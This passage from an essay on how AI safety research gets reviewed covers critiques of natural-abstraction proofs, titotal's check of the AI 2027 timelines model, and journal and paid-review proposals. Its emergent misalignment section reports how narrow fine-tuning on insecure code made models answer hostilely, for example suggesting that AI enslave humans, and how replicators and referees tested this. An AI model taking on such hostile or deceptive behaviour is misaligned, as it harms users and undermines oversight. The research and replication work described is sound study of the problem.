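Lang and colleagues did not publish how many hours they spent on the review. They wrote a long essay, an appendix and a separate document of proofs, met with Wentworth, and received comments from several other researchers. If each of the three spent a month on it, at 160 hours a month and $50 an hour, the review would have cost $24,000. That is about 7% of the $330,000 in grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made or recommended for Wentworth and his apprentice. Even a willing expert may not complete a thorough review. Another researcher, who had studied Wentworth's work in 2022, planned one but gave up, and instead posted what they called a half-hearted review 12 days after Lang and colleagues posted theirs. It was harsher, and its author thought Lang and colleagues' review was better overall.

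Wentworth got this attention because he was already influential. One of the three reviewers later explained that many newcomers to AI safety were excited about natural abstractions and that some overestimated the progress so far. A careful critique could therefore change what a good number of people worked on. Reviewers have no such incentive to critique a researcher with 20 readers, even if the work is better.

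The same reviewer stood by the criticisms but was unsure how useful the review had been, mainly because people discussed natural abstractions much less afterwards. The review has had some lasting use as an introduction, and the research group Dovetail recommends it to newcomers on its page *Convergence of abstractions*. Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in the 2025 proof during a Dovetail project.

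Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, and two of the four people it names are Wentworth and Lorell. An outsider would first have to learn the subject and, if the work is in informal posts, reconstruct its claims. Independent researchers can save reviewers that reconstruction by stating each main claim exactly and marking which ones they have proved. Wentworth and Lorell had done this by 2025, and finding a fatal error then took about 20 hours.

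## An outsider's check of the AI 2027 timeline model

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist with no standing in AI research, critiqued a forecast by the AI Futures Project in his spare time. The forecasters had published their code, which made their work easier to start testing than Wentworth's, where reviewers first had to reconstruct many of the claims.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The project counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks.

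The story came with five research supplements, and titotal examined only the one on timelines. That supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

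### How the model produced a date

The simpler of the supplement's two methods relies on measurements by the evaluator METR. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI system succeeds a given share of the time. This length is the system's "time horizon". The model has five steps:

1. Start with the best public system of the day, which had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 15 minutes.
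2. Decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland's central guess was 10 years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks.
3. Work out how long the horizon takes to get there. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months. After that, every doubling takes the same time (exponential growth), 10% less time than the one before (superexponential), or 10% more. Lifland gave these options probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.
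4. Add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and allow for companies having better systems in-house than they release.
5. Shorten the result, because AI tools will increasingly speed up AI research itself.

A program ran these steps many times with values drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, so half the runs produced a superhuman coder by then. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039. The forecasters preferred the second method, which estimates when AI systems will reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for abilities the tasks don't test. It gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic and 2028 for Lifland.

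The scenario's authors did not all expect 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The supplement described the superexponential curve in words and gave no equation for it. Working from the code, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived one. Let $T_0$ be the length of the first doubling and $\alpha$ the share by which each later one shrinks. Then $n$ doublings take

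$$T_0\left[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]=\frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right].$$

However large $n$ gets, the total never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a shrinkage of 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Written as a function of time, the horizon is

$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

where $H_0$ is the starting horizon. The exponent is negative (about −6.6 here), so $H$ becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at $t=T_0/\alpha$. The starting horizon does not appear in that date at all.

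The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach Lifland's figure of 10 years, with each year counted as 2,000 working hours, from the real starting point and from an absurd one. It leaves out steps 4 and 5.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | All doublings take 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

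Making the starting value 60 billion times lower delays the forecast by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user had tried the same change in the full simulation, which mixes the curves. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

As titotal acknowledged, a formula that goes to infinity can still be useful, because the forecasters needed the curve only up to a threshold. He objected that such an odd curve needs strong support and had very little. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the ease of doubling depends on how capable the system already is. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds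 would take about 16 years, and the curve would not reach infinity for more than 160 years.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but the published program did not include the rule. The omission also affects realistic cases. If METR had overestimated the horizon and the true figure was seven and a half minutes, the rule would delay the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by five months, while the published formula delays it by less than one month.

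The shrinkage rate matters more. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed it at 10% in every run and did not explain the choice. At 5%, the 37 months in the table become 51, and at 15% they become 28. Because the program varies nearly everything else but holds this rate constant, its range of dates is too narrow. Lifland's later version varies the rate.

The data were also too limited to determine the shape of the curve. METR had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them that matched about equally well. Each had three adjustable parameters and grew faster than an exponential. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon while the other reached only a few months. The AI 2027 team liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

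They still defended superexponential growth, and by December they thought they should have given it more than 45%. Their best guess was that an AI system vastly better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If so, and if companies can build such a system with finite computing power, growth must eventually outpace any exponential. The first premise is uncertain because METR's measure depends on how often a system succeeds, not on whether it beats people. For this reason, the original supplement had acknowledged that horizons might never become infinite. Even if the argument holds, it does not show that the speed-up had begun at 15 minutes or that it is 10% per doubling. Lifland himself estimated how much easier successive doublings should get and found the formula too aggressive at short horizons.

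### A bug, an unused calculation and a misleading graph

For step 5, the program used a multiplier for how much AI tools speed up research. It started at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's version, rose to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. As a test, titotal ran the program backwards and got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. The result also implied that research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated in the supplement that AI tools had sped up one part of that research, the improvement of algorithms, by 3 to 30%.

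The critique blamed a badly chosen equation, but the authors traced the problem to a bug. With $p$ as the share of the way to a superhuman coder, the program computed the first of these when Lifland had meant the second:

$$1.1\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+0.1\left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{p}.$$

Halfway there, the first gives 3.06 and the second 1.87, so the program greatly overestimated how much AI would help along the way. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past data much better. The authors attributed this largely to luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publication. They admitted that they would have noticed the bug if they had.

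In the second method, titotal found a calculation that the program never used. A curve fitted to RE-Bench scores in the supplement put the date for reaching top human performance between early 2026 and early 2027. The program instead used ranges that the forecasters had entered by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal called the write-up false on this point, but apologised because a table did give the hand-entered ranges. The authors agreed that they had explained it badly and later dropped RE-Bench from their model.

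A graph that appeared on the *AI 2027* website, and that Kokotajlo and Alexander also shared elsewhere, did not come from the model. It showed each doubling getting 15% easier, instead of 10% as in the model. The authors had compared new AI systems with this graph as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland checked it against real runs of the model and accepted that it was unrepresentative. The authors later found a separate bug in the code that drew it.

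### What changed and what the authors disputed

Lifland had read a draft of the critique for factual errors, and he replied for himself and Kokotajlo on the day it appeared. He thanked titotal, listed the mistakes they accepted, and awarded him $500 under the project's advertised bounty for corrections. They removed one argument for superexponential growth, based on the shrinking delay before companies release new systems, because titotal had shown that it supported slower growth if anything. Lifland first wrote that he did not expect the criticisms to change their overall median significantly, but he later edited the comment to say that they plausibly would.

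Another critic, Peter Johnson, had also received $500. According to the December response, fixing every problem he and titotal had raised, plus a few minor ones the forecasters found themselves, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Titotal's critique doesn't account for the whole change, since Lifland had already posted a revised version with later dates shortly before the critique came out. Still, 27 months is a large correction to a forecast that had put the event about 28 months away.

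The AI 2027 team could fairly say that a 30% chance was still a serious possibility, and they did not accept that the model was "bad". They argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to start law school, and that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Titotal argued that a model needs strong theoretical support or a good match with data before anyone bases life decisions on it, and he recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed with the recommendation, but thought nobody could follow it without some idea of how likely different dates were.

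The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced both methods at the end of 2025. It predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed AI tools would help less before then. The bug was in the part of the old program that modelled this help, though the authors had also rebuilt much else.

### Other readers' verdicts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gave the most detailed outside judgement in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, going through the objections one by one. He agreed with titotal about the missing uncertainty, the release delays, the mismatch in research speed and the graph, and accepted that the nanosecond test had exposed a fault. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, and concluded that the criticisms changed the probable dates without undermining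 the basic picture.

In a comment on the critique, Ben West asked which better model people should use instead. Gregory Lewis replied that titotal was arguing that the modelling should not persuade anyone who didn't already find the scenario credible, not that 2027 was slightly less plausible than the AI 2027 team thought. Lewis's reading seems right, and the team's own account partly supports it. Kokotajlo said that they had written the story and the supplements in parallel and had used the timelines model mostly as a sanity check. He said they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible, but they had not derived the date from it.

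Mowshowitz also reports that the economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as proof that writers on AI risk should submit to traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered, "This is the peer! This is the review!" He has a point, because titotal went deeper than most conference reviewers could. But the critique came 11 weeks after the scenario, when a very large audience had already seen the uncorrected dates. Titotal had at first been content to ignore the work and wait for its predictions to fail, and he wrote the critique only because the scenario had become famous and kept spreading.

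### What the critic needed, and what nobody checked first

The write-up did not include the superexponential formula or show that the RE-Bench curve went unused, so titotal needed the program itself, which was only about 300 lines long. The code let him make claims that other people could test. They can confirm the 45 months by summing a geometric series and get the strange figure for 2022 by running the program backwards.

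This is also why his lack of credentials mattered so little. Readers did not have to trust a pseudonym, and he published the code behind his graphs. Mowshowitz noted that titotal's blog specialised in debunking claims about superintelligence, which might suggest a bias, but he judged the objections separately and accepted many of them. Expertise would have helped on some questions. When titotal doubted that long coding projects get easier for AI systems in the way the authors assumed, he admitted he had no experience of AI laboratories. He also claimed that only a superintelligence could do a task that would take a person a thousand years, until readers pointed out that some existing software represents that much labour.

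The project sought plenty of feedback before publication but got very little on the model. According to its website, hundreds of people reviewed the scenario, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The team later commented that they had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts of the scenario, but almost nobody looked at it. They also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to work on the model, mainly by supplying their own parameter estimates, and made them co-authors. None of these people raised titotal's objections. The team put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario. After publication, they paid two outsiders $500 each for finding faults, and they could have made the same offer to a few modellers a month earlier.

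### The forecast in late 2026

For most of 2026, progress seemed to be running behind the scenario. When the AI 2027 team moved its forecasts to later dates, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described them as "backpedaling". In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was already moving the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

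By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to agree with part of titotal's case. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement over superexponential growth that could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other methods, based on how much AI tools speed up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

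In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had probably caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

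The original program did not compute what Lifland had intended, so the arrival of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would not show that the model was sound. The uncorrected model gave that outcome a probability of about 55%, and the corrected one about 30%, so it would favour the uncorrected version by less than two to one. If no superhuman coder arrives by then, that would favour the corrected version by about 1.6 to one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than the previous 18 months brought. When progress is faster than expected, a model with errors that favour early dates can look good by luck.

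In August, even the most aggressive version of the authors' newer, more careful model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, so if METR's estimate is right, something in the model was probably wrong. The authors have started looking for the cause.

Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate the way titotal checked the 2025 forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR lists what it had to leave out, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days after METR's report, warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked for corrections. A critic could look for mistakes in how the project got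 from METR's estimate to 2027, but would have to take the estimate itself on trust.

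## How the emergent misalignment result was reviewed and replicated

Titotal could test the AI 2027 forecast by running its authors' program, but outsiders can repeat an experiment in full. In February 2025 a team led from Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, posted the emergent misalignment result, which surprised many researchers. By the end of June, trainees on a short course, a university group and OpenAI had all run follow-up experiments. *Nature* published the paper in January 2026, along with the referees' reports.

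The team had fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Afterwards, the model also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment.

A poster for the conference version, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), lists the eight authors' affiliations. Jan Betley was at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, and Owain Evans was at both Truthful AI and the University of California, Berkeley. Daniel Tan was at University College London, Anna Sztyber-Betley at the Warsaw University of Technology, and Xuchan Bao at the University of Toronto. Niels Warncke was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, also a nonprofit, and Martín Soto was at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Only Nathan Labenz was listed as independent. Because four of the eight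 authors named a university, the case is better evidence about small nonprofits than about people who work alone.

### The experiment

The team found the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In an earlier project, they had asked whether models can describe habits learned in training. A model trained on insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The team decided to check whether it really was misaligned.

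The main experiment had four steps:

1. The team collected 6,000 requests for simple code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They removed comments and anything else that referred to security.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on one pass through these examples, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.
3. They repeatedly asked the result eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
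4. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and the team discarded the incoherent ones.

About 20% of the answers to the eight main questions were misaligned. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested a dangerous dose of sleeping pills to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The rate was about 6% on 48 further questions that the team had fixed in advance. This is the better estimate of how widespread the behaviour was, because the team had picked the main eight after seeing that they produced interesting answers.

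Three comparison models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The team had trained one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model), and one on the same insecure code but with users requesting it, for instance for a computer security class. The code alone therefore could not explain the effect. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so it was not simply jailbroken.

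The team got similar results from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and from GPT-4o trained on sequences full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked for answers as code.

### First reactions

Many people on Twitter said the result was obvious, which Evans had anticipated. Before release, the team had shown researchers a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The survey took little effort and answered an objection that is very hard to settle after release.

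Yudkowsky thought the emergent misalignment finding was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that models learn good behaviours as a connected whole. His reaction was not evidence that the result was correct, and he warned that somebody might point out a bug or a better explanation within a week.

Nobody reported a bug, but several people proposed explanations. Colin Fraser suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o both to write secure code and to avoid dangerous advice, and that reversing the first behaviour had also reversed the second. If so, the effect should not appear in a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Mowshowitz listed about nine follow-up experiments and called testing a base model the top priority.

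By April the team had tested base models, and Evans (2025) reported in a talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, that they showed the effect too. The team's later poster gives the probability of a misaligned answer as 58% after training on insecure code and 2.6% after training on secure code. Fraser's explanation was therefore wrong, or at least incomplete. The 58% figure came from training data that labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". With the labels "User_1" and "User_2", the probability fell to 5.6%, so the model seems to learn something about how an assistant behaves.

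### Repeating the experiment

The team had released its training file, so outsiders could build the same model. An early post on the Alignment Forum, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, reported a replication using the published settings. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the new model proposed mandatory kindness and a network of "empathy centers". The replicators suspected that fine-tuning had stripped away OpenAI's training and left something closer to a raw text predictor. They collected 100 answers from the new model and 100 from ordinary GPT-4o to prompts about religion and drunkenness. An AI judge rated the new model's answers as much more likely to have been written by a human.

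The kind answer proves little, since the original model gave misaligned answers to that question only about half the time. One of the paper's authors replied that the replicators should have compared the insecure-code model with the secure-code one, because fine-tuning on secure code also makes GPT-4o less coherent. The replicators had rebuilt the model without repeating the test that supported the paper's claim. They agreed that the comparison was worth trying, and had already admitted that their theory did not explain the result with numbers.

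In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) describe a replication, with some extensions, that they did in the final project week of ARENA, a training course.

Larger studies tested whether the effect was specific to insecure code. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The misalignment rate reached 40% on the original eight questions, and more of the answers were coherent. Betley and his co-authors told *Nature*'s referees that models as small as half a billion parameters showed the effect, in a summary the journal published in its *Peer Review File*.

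OpenAI found the effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which outsiders could not have tested. When its researchers mixed good and bad examples, it took about 75% bad examples to produce misalignment with insecure code, but only 25% with medical advice. A little further training on good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

Another follow-up, by James Chua and others, came from Evans's own group, so it was not an independent replication. It is useful because it tested several datasets on the same two models. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers. Most figures come from the *Peer Review File*, but the zero rate comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

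| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Harmful legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Harmful security advice | 51% | 14% |
| Insecure code | 48% | 0% |

A group that had the resources to test only one open model might have picked Qwen3-32B, trained it on the original file, found no emergent misalignment, and reported that the result did not replicate. That would have been true of Qwen3-32B but misleading about whether the effect occurs in other models.

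### What *Nature*'s referees asked for

The emergent misalignment paper's first formal review decision came from ICML, which accepted it as a spotlight poster for July 2025 and gave it a talk. The talk adds little evidence of the paper's quality beyond the acceptance, because the two NeurIPS committees rarely chose the same papers for special attention.

*Nature*'s review file is more informative. It contains two rounds of reports from three referees, but the third had worked with one of the others, so there were effectively two opinions. The first referee called the finding very surprising, asked for a clearer explanation of which hypothesis each experiment tested, and recommended acceptance after the revision.

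The second referee found the observations "original, but of questionable significance". The referee asked whether the effect was a basic property of language models, a quirk of code or an artefact of one dataset, and requested a long list of changes.

| Request from the second referee | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| Control experiments for the numbers dataset | Ran two with harmless numbers and found no misalignment |
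| Tests with less random sampling | Ran them and found the effect at every setting |
| Tests on training data from other subjects | Cited the follow-up studies |
| Tests of possible defences | Cited the follow-up studies |
| A control using harmless code with sinister vocabulary | Argued that it was unnecessary |
| A name other than "emergent misalignment" | Kept the name and defended it |

The number controls improved the paper most. Without them, a reader could not tell whether the sinister numbers caused the misalignment or whether training on any list of numbers would have the same effect. The authors were also right that vocabulary did not explain the result. Their 6,000 examples contained neither "kill" nor "exploit", and the comparison model, trained on the same words in examples where the user requested insecure code, did not become misaligned.

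In the second round, the referee's main objection was that a 2024 study had already found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses requests. The referee argued that a narrow dataset could presumably disrupt this direction, so broad effects were unsurprising. The authors answered convincingly that whether a model refuses harmful requests is a separate matter from whether it volunteers harmful answers to innocent questions, and that their comparison with jailbroken models showed the difference. Mowshowitz had made much the same point about the 2024 study in the week the preprint appeared. The referee's misunderstanding was still useful, because it led the authors to rewrite their introduction to separate misuse by people from misalignment in the model.

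Other replies were weaker. The referee doubted that anyone would train a real product on data like this. The authors answered that OpenAI had found "a form of emergent misalignment" in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, but earlier in the same document they had reported that those models became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned. They also defended their eight questions by saying that later studies had used them, but being convenient to reuse doesn't make the questions representative.

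Their defence of the name has a similar problem. They relied on a 2022 definition, under which an ability is emergent if large models have it and small ones do not. But they had also told the referee about misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters. The effect does tend to grow with size, but that fits the definition only loosely.

The referee ended the second report with substantial reservations and asked for defences and a rigorous analysis of the cause. The authors added a paragraph on other people's work on defences, but judged new tests of defences to be beyond the paper's scope. They reported that the editor had agreed they could cite the follow-up studies instead of repeating them. *Nature* published the paper on 14 January 2026.

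Neither referee reported retraining a model. The second referee had not run the code when writing their first report, and the co-reviewer later noted only that it ran. The referees improved the controls and the argument, but they relied on the authors' central measurement. The best evidence that the effect extended beyond the original datasets came from the follow-up studies, which the authors cited heavily in their replies. Publication in *Nature* and the 2025 replications are therefore not two independent confirmations.

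### A narrower result by late 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the most demanding replication. They wrote 240 new prompts, used a model from a different company as the judge, and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on their prompts and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. These results are stronger support than a replication with the original eight questions would be, because faults in those questions or in the original judge could not have affected them.

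Among 12 open models, however, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a statistically significant effect in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. Some of the non-significant results may be due to the small number of runs. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, became more misaligned both times, by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale, but only the second change was significant. Even so, the results rule out the claim that training on insecure code reliably makes language models in general misaligned.

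Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. They concluded that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Evans had reported in 2025 that the insecure-code and secure-code models diverged very early in training. The findings probably differ partly because the teams used different measurements. Evans's team tracked the probabilities of particular answers, which can reveal small shifts, while Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last point without a statistically significant change. Early stopping clearly reduces misalignment, but a model that passes Schreiber and Goldstein's test may still be slightly misaligned.

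*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a similar doubt about repairing a model afterwards. It describes GPT-4o models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The second stage greatly reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but a low rate remained when the prompts resembled the original coding data. A developer who used only the standard test could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. Another method removes selected directions from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that earlier researchers used this method to reduce misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B roughly tenfold.

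The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute. OpenAI's researchers had found internal features that they interpreted as a "toxic persona", and the Imperial group had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared a direction of misalignment. Betley and his co-authors cited OpenAI's finding, among other evidence, when the second referee objected that they had too little evidence for misaligned personas.

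Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge both explanations. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Presenting the same training content as code instead of as a request for advice cut the effect by about half on average.

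They also found that the shared direction depended on the data. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned. The second referee's caution about personas now looks better founded than it did in 2025. But the matter is not settled, and *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) still presents a shared representation of misalignment as a leading explanation.

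Several teams have seen narrow training make GPT-4o and various other models misaligned on unrelated questions, so the core observation has held up. The 20% figure applies to one model and eight selected questions, and nobody has established why the effect happens.

### Why so many people could check it

Replicating the emergent misalignment result required a file of 6,000 examples, a few published settings and either an OpenAI account or an open model. The Alignment Forum group and the ARENA trainees therefore needed neither permission from Truthful AI nor a laboratory of their own. Wentworth and Lorell's faulty 2025 proof was just as public, but only people who knew the relevant mathematics could check it. Outsiders began testing both results before either had been through journal review, and only the emergent misalignment result held up.

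Low cost also had a drawback, because many teams reused the original eight questions, which made their rates easy to compare but gave them all the same selection problem. Researchers studying GPT-4o also depend on OpenAI. Schreiber and Goldstein could save their open models every few training steps to see when misalignment began, but OpenAI's service did not let them do this with GPT-4o, the model in which the effect had first attracted attention.

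Openness would probably have achieved much less if the finding had been dull. The preprint had 72 citations after about seven months, and the authors mentioned this to the referees as a sign of its importance. Citations show how many people had a reason to look at a result, though they are a poor test of whether it is true. A small project that releases equally good data about an unremarkable effect may have to pay someone to repeat the experiment.

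## From forum comments to the Alignment Journal

People also check a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum more closely when they find it interesting. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes from users with a good record on the site count for more. A high score keeps a post in view for longer, so more people read it and comment. Once a year, LessWrong users nominate posts from the previous year that they think have held up, review them and vote on a ranking.

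The founders of the Alignment Forum hoped it would do what a journal does. In a wiki entry, Pablo (2022) quotes them as saying that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or journal, but that a forum promised "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They were right about the speed. Lifland replied to titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model on the day it appeared, whereas a journal would probably have needed weeks just to find reviewers.

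Forum review has been less comprehensive than its proponents hoped. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, complain that all but the most popular posts often lack deep expert review. Even popular posts don't always get it. Commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof about natural latents missed the flaw that Harwood and Gillen later found. Forum users have also noticed that comments tend to discuss whether a line of research is worth pursuing more than the details of the work. The yearly review comes too late to warn a post's first readers, and it covers only posts that somebody remembers well enough to nominate.

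### Adam Shimi's case for a journal

Adam Shimi, whose grant the Long-Term Future Fund had explained in detail, wanted something more thorough. In 2021 he argued in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* that alignment researchers had trouble getting their work properly reviewed. Reviewers at a large conference might send useful comments, but probably not on the questions alignment researchers cared about. He thought some work, such as the logical induction paper, hardly suited conferences at all. On the forum, authors rarely got feedback as deep as a referee's report.

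His proposed journal would take submissions all year. The editors would come from the big labs, perhaps with some independent researchers, and at least one reviewer of each paper would work in a different part of the field. Authors would have to explain how their research could help align AI systems, and separately assess whether publishing it might be dangerous. The journal would publish the reviews and everyone's names. Shimi saw little point in anonymity in such a small field. By the end of his PhD, he could usually work out which of the few qualified people had reviewed his papers.

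Several commenters thought that starting an AI safety journal was a bad idea, or at least too early. One had heard safety researchers say that a paper published in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence was probably not worth reading. Another argued that a journal mainly certifies quality, which it can do only if it has prestige. This commenter's conditions for starting one included about three tenured professors at top-ten universities who wanted to edit it, and more than 20 great papers a year that the leading AI venues would not take, compared with an estimated two or so at the time. A third feared that a journal would cut safety research off from mainstream AI. Having published in specialised journals in another field, they also doubted that its reviews would be better than the informal feedback they got on their AI safety ideas.

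Shimi replied that the only real peer review he saw for this kind of research took place in private Google documents, where authors ask people they know for comments. Other readers can at best guess from the acknowledgements that this happened. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later LessWrong post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), shows how well this can work for a well-connected author. He adapted it from a document for colleagues at Anthropic and thanks 19 people by name for discussions and comments. The post received 416 points and 100 comments. An author who knows nobody in the field has no such early readers and usually gets fewer comments after posting.

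People who give this private feedback have a good reason not to publish it. One experienced researcher estimated that a public version would take perhaps ten times the work, because it would have to meet a higher standard and make sense to readers with very different backgrounds. The same researcher doubted that open review would catch many errors, since typical forum commenters did not seem to know enough machine learning to judge a paper's details.

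The commenter who stressed prestige had a strong case when an author needs a publication to get a job. But an outside reader who wants to know whether a theorem is sound would find the reviewers' reasons more useful than the journal's rank, and neither private comments nor an ordinary acceptance makes those reasons public.

As a smaller first step, Shimi suggested reviewing posts on the Alignment Forum. Willing reviewers would sign up, and authors would spend tokens to request a review. One of the sceptics was interested enough to try this. Later in 2021, Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret published trial reviews of a few posts, including one by Daniel Kokotajlo. The trial stayed small and relied on volunteers, so it did not test whether payment would bring in the experts who had no time.

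### Paying reviewers at ODYSSEY

The first substantial test of payment was for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 meeting in the ILIAD series on mathematical approaches to alignment. *An Alignment Journal*, by Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, describes the scheme and a more generous one they proposed for the Alignment Journal.

| | ODYSSEY | Alignment Journal (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
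| Excellent review | $400 | Twice that |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $100 extra | $300 extra |
| Early delivery | Nothing extra | $100 for each week early |
| Average cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

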